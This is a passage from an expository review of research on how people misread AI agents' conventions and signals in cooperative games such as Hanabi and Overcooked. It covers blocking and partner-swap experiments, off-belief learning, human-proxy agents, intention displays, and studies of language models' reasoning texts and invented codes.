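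Fukushima and Puphal ran this test on pairs of fifth-level agents from Off-Belief Learning. They sorted plays by situation, including what hints had established about the card and how recently a hint had pointed to it. Whenever an agent preferred a play in the situation they were testing, they blocked it and took the agent's next choice. In separate games, they blocked plays at random with the same frequency. Every version used the same 1,000 decks.

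The situation that contributed most to the convention gap accounted for 12.6 percent of plays. Cards played in it failed about 57 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, so it looked like an important convention. Blocking these plays lowered the pair's score by 0.39 points per game, but blocking the same number of plays at random lowered it by 0.27. The 0.12-point difference attributable to the convention itself is small enough to be chance.

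Then they blocked the eight situations that contributed most. Blocking them one at a time lost a total of 0.77 points, while blocking them all at once lost 1.84.

Blocking one behaviour at a time misleads because the agents can use the same information in other ways. Each block alone may have little effect, even when blocking all of those ways together would have a large one. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint to it, the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. Plays of cards hinted earlier rose from 34 to 66 percent of the total and failed no more often than before. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, which is consistent with the delay.

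They then stopped the agents from playing cards that had received only colour hints. This removed the detour, and the score fell by 5.77 points. The convention gap shrank from 21.3 points to 3.5.

A designer who blocks one suspected convention and sees almost no loss could therefore wrongly conclude that the moves had no meaning. Without the random blocks, the designer could make the opposite mistake and credit the convention with the whole 0.39 points.

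The size of the convention gap is also a poor guide to how much a convention helps. Blocking the situation that ranked sixth raised the score slightly, and the pair scored 0.25 points higher than with random blocks. In a repeat with new decks and three agents, the advantage was 0.12 points, which Fukushima and Puphal called inconclusive. They concluded only that this convention had no detectable benefit.

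The agents didn't train again after the blocks, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar situations. With more training, they might find new detours and lose less.

Fukushima and Puphal did not test their blocks with people, but a designer could use the same method. In some games the agent would give no colour hints, and in others it would skip the same number of hints at random. If people lost fewer lives only in the games without colour hints, those hints would be the likely cause of the trouble. The designer would still have to check whether rank hints had come to serve the same function.

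### Swapping the partner

Some causes depend on who is playing with whom. A red hint that leads to a lost life with a person may work with the agent's training partner. If the agent was trained in self-play, the designer can put a copy of it in the person's seat, with the same hints and visible cards, and see what it plays. If the copy plays the blue 1, the hint probably followed a private convention. If it plays the red 2, it has picked the card that the person missed. This test doesn't work with Intentional, which ignores the intentions behind the hints it receives.

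Fukushima and Puphal tested learned agents with different partners. When the fifth-level agent played with a copy of itself, about 1 percent of its plays right after a colour hint to the card failed. With a first-level partner, 13.3 percent failed. Its policy had not changed, and it apparently still treated colour hints as requests, although the new partner used them differently. The first-level agent failed in only about 1 percent of its own plays in this situation.

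The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that two first-level agents scored together. The swap and the failure rates show that the stronger agent was losing lives by reading too much into its partner's hints. Someone who saw only the score might blame the weaker agent.

With people, the swap has to be secret. Someone who hears that they have a new partner may become more careful, or curious about how it differs, and so change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the hints.

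Suppose a person has played several games with Intentional, and Outer then replaces it without notice. A person with a fixed habit of playing recently hinted cards will keep playing them at the same rate, even after many failures. A person who thinks of each hint as a request should also keep playing them at first, but become more cautious when following the requests turns out badly. Someone who has only learned how often hinted cards succeed may change in much the same way.

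Announcing the swap could help separate the last two. If the experimenters tell another group that the new partner ignores the effect of its hints, people who reason about its intentions should adjust before the first failure, while those who rely on results alone should take longer. The comparison won't be perfect, since the announcement could make anyone more careful.

Fukushima and colleagues also call for experiments that swap partners. They note that the convention gap can't distinguish a person who reads hints as instructions from one who has adapted to the partner's statistics, or from one whose fixed rule happens to suit the partner. Eger and colleagues' experiment came close to this design by assigning partners at random without announcing them. But only 48 of the 228 participants met all three agents, and 122 met just one. The experimenters also didn't arrange the games to show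 how behaviour changed after a swap.

### Researchers tell stories about agents too

Researchers who study agents can also mistake a pattern for a purpose. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about learned game-playing agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. These maps highlight the parts of a screen that most affect a program's choice of action. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence.

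A popular story about learned agents comes from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks. Opening a tunnel through the wall lets the player get the ball behind it and hit many bricks from above. Saliency maps sometimes highlight the area around the tunnel, which can make it look as if the agent has learned to aim there.

If the agent has a general strategy of aiming at tunnels, the highlight on the map should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues trained an agent, shifted the bricks sideways and made new maps. The tunnel became less prominent on the map when it moved left and more prominent when it moved right. Moving the ball and the paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlight depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so it was poor evidence for a general strategy. The agent might still have learned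 to aim at tunnels in particular places.

Atrey and colleagues ran two more tests in Amidar, where the player travels along a network of paths and avoids enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the score on the screen, as if the agent used it to find its way. When they froze the displayed score, reset it, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers, the agent's performance got worse by different amounts, but the highlighting of the score hardly changed. The displayed score affected the agent, but the maps barely indicated how much changing it would hurt performance.

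The other story, which the researchers got from looking at the maps, was that the agent watched for nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of play, an enemy's distance was at most weakly related to how strongly the map highlighted it. Moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference.

Some published claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues ask what experiment could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something. They suggest that researchers state which objects the saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what it does as a result. Other people can then test the claim by moving the objects.

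## What makes misreading less likely?

A designer can make misreading less likely by changing how the agent learns to act, or by giving the person information beyond the agent's moves. Researchers have tried both approaches in Hanabi and Overcooked. However, they usually measure scores and opinions, and either can improve even if people misread as many moves as before.

### Agents without private codes

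Other-Play, which relabels colours during training, breaks some private conventions but leaves others, such as using rank hints to mean "play". Off-belief learning instead has the agent interpret its partner's past actions during training as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had taken them. At the first level, $\pi_0$ acts at random. But the agent expects both players to follow $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning, for the rest of the game.

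Let $o$ be everything the agent has seen and $h$ a possible set of hidden cards. In simplified form, the agent values an action $a$ as

$$Q(a\mid o)=\sum_h P(h\mid o,\pi_0)\,\big[R(h,a)+V^{\pi_1}(h,a)\big],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the reward still to come if both players follow $\pi_1$. A random partner doesn't hint red more often when the newest card is playable. To the agent, a red hint therefore shows which cards are red and almost nothing else. A code such as "red means play your newest card" can't get started, because the receiver never learns to draw that conclusion.

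In the game with the cat, the dog and the light bulb, for example, Bob sees that the bulb is on. If Alice was acting at random, the cat and the dog are still equally likely, so a guess is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$ and Bob does better by quitting for half a point. Alice expects this, so using the bulb is worth only 0.5 to her. Quitting is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth $10 - 5 = 5$, because Bob will then see the animal and guess correctly. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the first-level agents all removed the barrier and earned 5 points with partners from any run. Agents that expected Bob to keep acting at random quit.

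Hanabi has too many possible hands to list, so Hu and colleagues first trained a network on games of random play to predict an agent's own cards. Each time the learning agent chooses an action, the program draws a hand from the network's predictions and simulates the action and the partner's reply as if the agent held that hand. The agent learns from the points scored in this simulated game.

Hu and colleagues also proved that each choice of $\pi_0$ leads to a single policy if the designer fixes how randomly the agent chooses between actions. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same policy. In Hanabi, first-level agents scored nearly as well with agents from other runs (20.85 points on average) as with copies of themselves (20.92).

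Each later level uses the level below it as $\pi_0$. A second-level agent assumes that its partner has been acting like a first-level agent, which tends to share useful facts. If the partner repeatedly gives no hint about a card, for example, the second-level agent can infer that the card probably isn't playable.

The table combines two sets of results. Fukushima and colleagues measured the convention gap at each level over 1,000 games between copies of the same agent. Hu and colleagues paired agents from the first four levels with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate how people played on an online board game platform.

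| Level | Literal failure probability | Share that failed | Convention gap (points) | Average score with Clone Bot |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 | Not reported |

Other-Play agents averaged only 8.6 points with Clone Bot. The first level did better with Clone Bot, and the second level did better still by inferring a little more from its partner's actions.

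The gap at the first level is small but not zero, because a first-level agent chooses hints that its partner can use. Its choices therefore carry some information about the cards, even though its training doesn't teach it to look for such information in its partner's hints.

People can still read too much into a first-level agent's hints. They played a card right after most of the hints they got from the rule-based agent Outer, and they could do the same with a first-level agent. First-level agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 percent of the cards they played. Such an agent probably often gives a hint that works only if its partner waits for a second one, so a person who plays the card after the first hint plays too early. Fifth-level agents lost lives in a similar way when they played with first-level partners.

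The method also suits Hanabi better than Overcooked because Hanabi players take turns. If two cooks decide at the same moment whether to pass on the left or the right, neither has seen a choice by the other to reinterpret, so training can settle on either side, as in self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the decisions as separate turns and hiding the first from the player who goes second, but the order of the turns can change what the agents learn.

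### Learning from human games

An agent could instead learn the conventions that people already use. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human Hanabi players, called human proxies. They started by training networks on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live to predict a player's next move.

Imitators like these do well in familiar positions and badly in unfamiliar ones. The two imitators for two-player games lost all their lives in 11 and 18 percent of games with copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained them further with reinforcement learning and added a penalty for drifting away from human play. Training minimizes

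$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{imitator}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big).$$

The first term falls as the proxy plays better. The second term is a penalty that rises when the proxy rarely takes actions the imitator would often take, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. After this training, the two proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and ran out of lives in at most 0.1 percent of games. Without the penalty, the same procedure produced agents that played badly or no longer fit human conventions.

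The proxies stayed fairly close to human play. In games kept out of the training data, their top-ranked action matched the person's 63 percent of the time, slightly less often than the imitators' did. The person's action was among the proxies' top four 95 percent of the time.

Other researchers can now test their agents with the proxies and train on a public sample of 1,858 two-player games. These are some of the first results for two players:

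| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---:|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator | Public sample | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitator alone | Public sample | 2.12 |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator | Full collection | 22.59 |
| The proxies themselves | Full collection | 22.76 |

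Training toward human conventions worked almost perfectly with the full collection of human games, although this agent's practice partner had learned from the same games as the proxies. With the public sample, it did worse than off-belief learning, which used no human games.

Dizdarević and colleagues also tried giving the conventions to a language model in words. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points when its prompt gave only the state of the game and 9.91 when the prompt also described the conventions. Its median score was zero in both cases, over just 100 games.

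The proxies are programs, and Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate test would be games with people. The choice of people would matter a lot. All the games in the collection follow the H-group conventions, a set of strategies that the hanab.live community teaches and players combine in different ways. The two-player games in the public sample average 23.37 points, and none scored below 13. In Eger and colleagues' experiment, people averaged 12.1 points with Intentional, their best partner under the official rules.

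A casual player could easily confuse an agent trained on the hanab.live games. Like Full, the agent may read too much into a purely informative hint, treating it as a request and losing a life. The player may also miss the agent's own requests, especially when the agent uses a hint about one card to request another.

### Showing the agent's next steps

A designer can also show the person what the agent is about to do, without changing the agent. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* describes a separate network that uses an Overcooked agent's last ten steps to predict its next three actions. The screen shows these predictions as arrows and icons along the agent's expected path. The predictor learns from recordings of the agent's games with other programs, so it doesn't need access to the agent's policy.

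*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* tested 87 people in three groups. One group saw the trained predictor's arrows, another saw random predictions without knowing they were random, and the third saw no predictions. Everyone played 80-second games in five kitchens with two learned agents, one trained through self-play and the other trained with a varied group of partners, including half-trained ones.

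The real predictions raised scores in four of the five kitchens. The exception was a large kitchen where one cook could fill the pots and the other could serve, so their paths hardly crossed. Random predictions didn't help, which makes it unlikely that people did better just because they had arrows to look at. People who saw the real predictions also said they could predict the agent's intentions better. (The tests of these ratings appear to count several answers from the same person as if they came from different people, so they are less certain than they look.)

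In games with people, the predicted actions were right 60 to 82 percent of the time for the self-play agent, depending on the kitchen, and 77 to 87 percent for the other agent. If errors were independent, all three arrows would be right only 22 percent of the time at the lowest of these rates and 66 percent at the highest. Errors probably cluster, so the real figures should be somewhat higher.

The display seems to help by making some interpretations unnecessary. When an agent stops in a corridor and the arrows point away from a person, that person can walk on without knowing why it stopped, though they may still believe it is being polite. The researchers note that the predictor shows only actions, so people have to work out the intention behind them themselves.

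Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, found no such improvement in scores. Their Overcooked agent used a planning algorithm and was not trained, so the display could show its actual intentions, from its larger goals down to its movements. Thirty of the 60 participants saw this information, and every participant played 50 missions of 50 seconds.

The two groups' scores did not differ detectably (p = 0.37). But people who saw the agent's intentions trusted it more (p = 0.028), thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019), and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046). Le Guillou and colleagues also measured the agent's actual contribution, and the display changed people's impression of that contribution more than it changed the contribution itself.

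The agent may not have been worth coordinating with. Teams scored lower when the agent did more of the work, and Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that people did better by working on their own. The game also ran at ten steps per second, twice as fast as in the study with the predictor, which left people less time to use the information. Either difference could explain why only one display raised scores. The extra trust is a concern if people take the clear display of an agent's plan as evidence that the plan is good.

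### Teammates that send messages

An agent that can talk could tell the person what a pause means. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, built a teammate for a burger-making version of Overcooked. It had no special training for the game, and used hand-written rules for moment-to-moment play and a language model, GPT-4o mini, to adjust the plan every 25 time steps. In one version, the model also summarized the person's habits and likely plans every 75 steps, and used this summary to choose its actions and messages.

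The analysis covers 68 people in four groups. In one group, both partners could send messages. In two others, only the person or only the agent could, and in the last group neither could. Everyone played three games with the version that modelled its partner and three with the version that didn't, without being told which was which. These are the averages of each person's best score:

| Who could send messages | Without a model of the person | With a model of the person |
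|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Only the agent | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Only the person | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The model of the person made no significant difference to these scores. It had seemed to help in a test with a program as the partner, where the average rose from 115.5 to 136 over ten games. People agreed more with "I feel the agent understands me" when the agent used the model (p < 0.001). They also agreed very slightly more that they understood the agent.

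Messages didn't help scores either. The group without any messages did best, beating the group with messages in both directions by about 15 points, roughly the value of one lettuce burger. With only 16 to 18 people in each group, the size of this difference is uncertain. The players' comments suggest a reason. Sending messages took time away from cooking, and most people who could receive messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead. Those who read the messages said they could avoid tasks that the agent was already doing.

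Some players told Zhang and colleagues that they understood the agent by looking for patterns, such as whether one action always came right after another. Looking for patterns might lead a person to believe that an agent taps before it swaps sides. The agent's messages could correct such a belief only if they were accurate and people read them. In this agent, one module wrote the messages and another chose the actions, so the messages could in principle fail to match the actions.

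### Misreading the explanation

People can also misread an agent's account of itself. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers can easily take this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which of its sentences the model depended on.

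Researchers took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which affected the later sentence.

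People chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Nobody got more than 48 percent right. Taking longer over a question didn't help, and neither did experience with AI. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of people chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40 percent of the time. Accuracy was 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21 percent, slightly worse than guessing, for Qwen-3's.

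In one example, a model solves a problem about a man who runs several 60-metre sprints. It repeats the facts of the problem, writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and later states that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence, which looks like filler, sent the model in another direction. Deleting the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres changed nothing important, although a reader would naturally see it as the reason for the later statement.

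This test defines dependence narrowly. The problem also gives the length of each sprint, 60 metres, so the model could still find the number after the deletion. A reader who thought the model had used the earlier sentence might have been partly right. The texts were also the model's working, whereas a teammate's message such as "I'm cooking the beef" is short, and the other player can check it by looking at the stove. The study is therefore better evidence against trusting an agent's long explanations than against letting it announce its next task.

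### Codes that language models invent

Language models can also invent arbitrary signals and give reasons for them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a written version of the game with the cat, the dog and the light bulb. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light was better than the other, but it still chose "on" for cat because switching the light on was an action and the cat was the first option. GPT-5.2 concluded that "on" naturally meant dog, as a kind of warning. The pair lost 10 points when they could have had a guaranteed 5.

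Both explanations sound sensible, and someone who had read only one might have thought the code was obvious. Some models, though, used no code. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so a partner who inferred an animal from it would have been seeing a meaning that wasn't there.

The same thing happened in a miniature version of Hanabi. In a common failure, the model receiving a hint interpreted it using a convention familiar from human games, that players hint only at cards the pair will eventually play. The rule was reasonable, as it was for the people who played with Outer, but the model's partner was not following it.

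More capable models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution, removing the barrier. Models did worse when told that they were playing with a copy of themselves, and GPT-5.2's rate of removing the barrier fell from about 75 percent to about 5 percent. Most of the tests used models from late 2025. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

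The researchers then briefly advised the models, in the prompts, to avoid any signal whose meaning they could swap for another without changing the game. With this advice, the models consistently removed the barrier. The advice reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when the models wrote a complete strategy as code. It also made the models too cautious in games where partners had to work out a convention as they played, because the models kept choosing the safe option. All of these tests paired programs with programs, so they don't show whether people would understand the more cautious models better.

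### Telling people that some moves mean nothing

The simplest remedy would be a sentence in the instructions, such as "Some of this agent's moves have no meaning." A brief search found no trial of such a warning. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* showed one group of players random predictions, drawn as arrows, without telling them that the arrows were random. It would have been convenient to test a similar warning on that group.

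There is some reason to expect a warning to work. In the invented example with the onion, the person was too sure they had seen a signal because they thought aimless loops were very rare. A warning could correct that estimate.

But a general warning might make people ignore real signals as well as imagined ones. Fukushima and colleagues found that with Full and Intentional, the cards people played failed less often than the literally safest cards in their hands would have. A warned player who switched to the literally safest card would probably lose more lives with those agents. Switching would not clearly help with Outer either, so the player would have to play less often and wait for more hints.

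A useful warning would therefore have to be specific. "This agent's hints are not requests, so wait until you are sure" would suit Outer, and "it gets stuck when there are plates on the counters" would suit the cook with the onion. If an agent has a private convention, a warning that its hints mean nothing would be false. It would help the player more to learn that "red" means "play your newest card".
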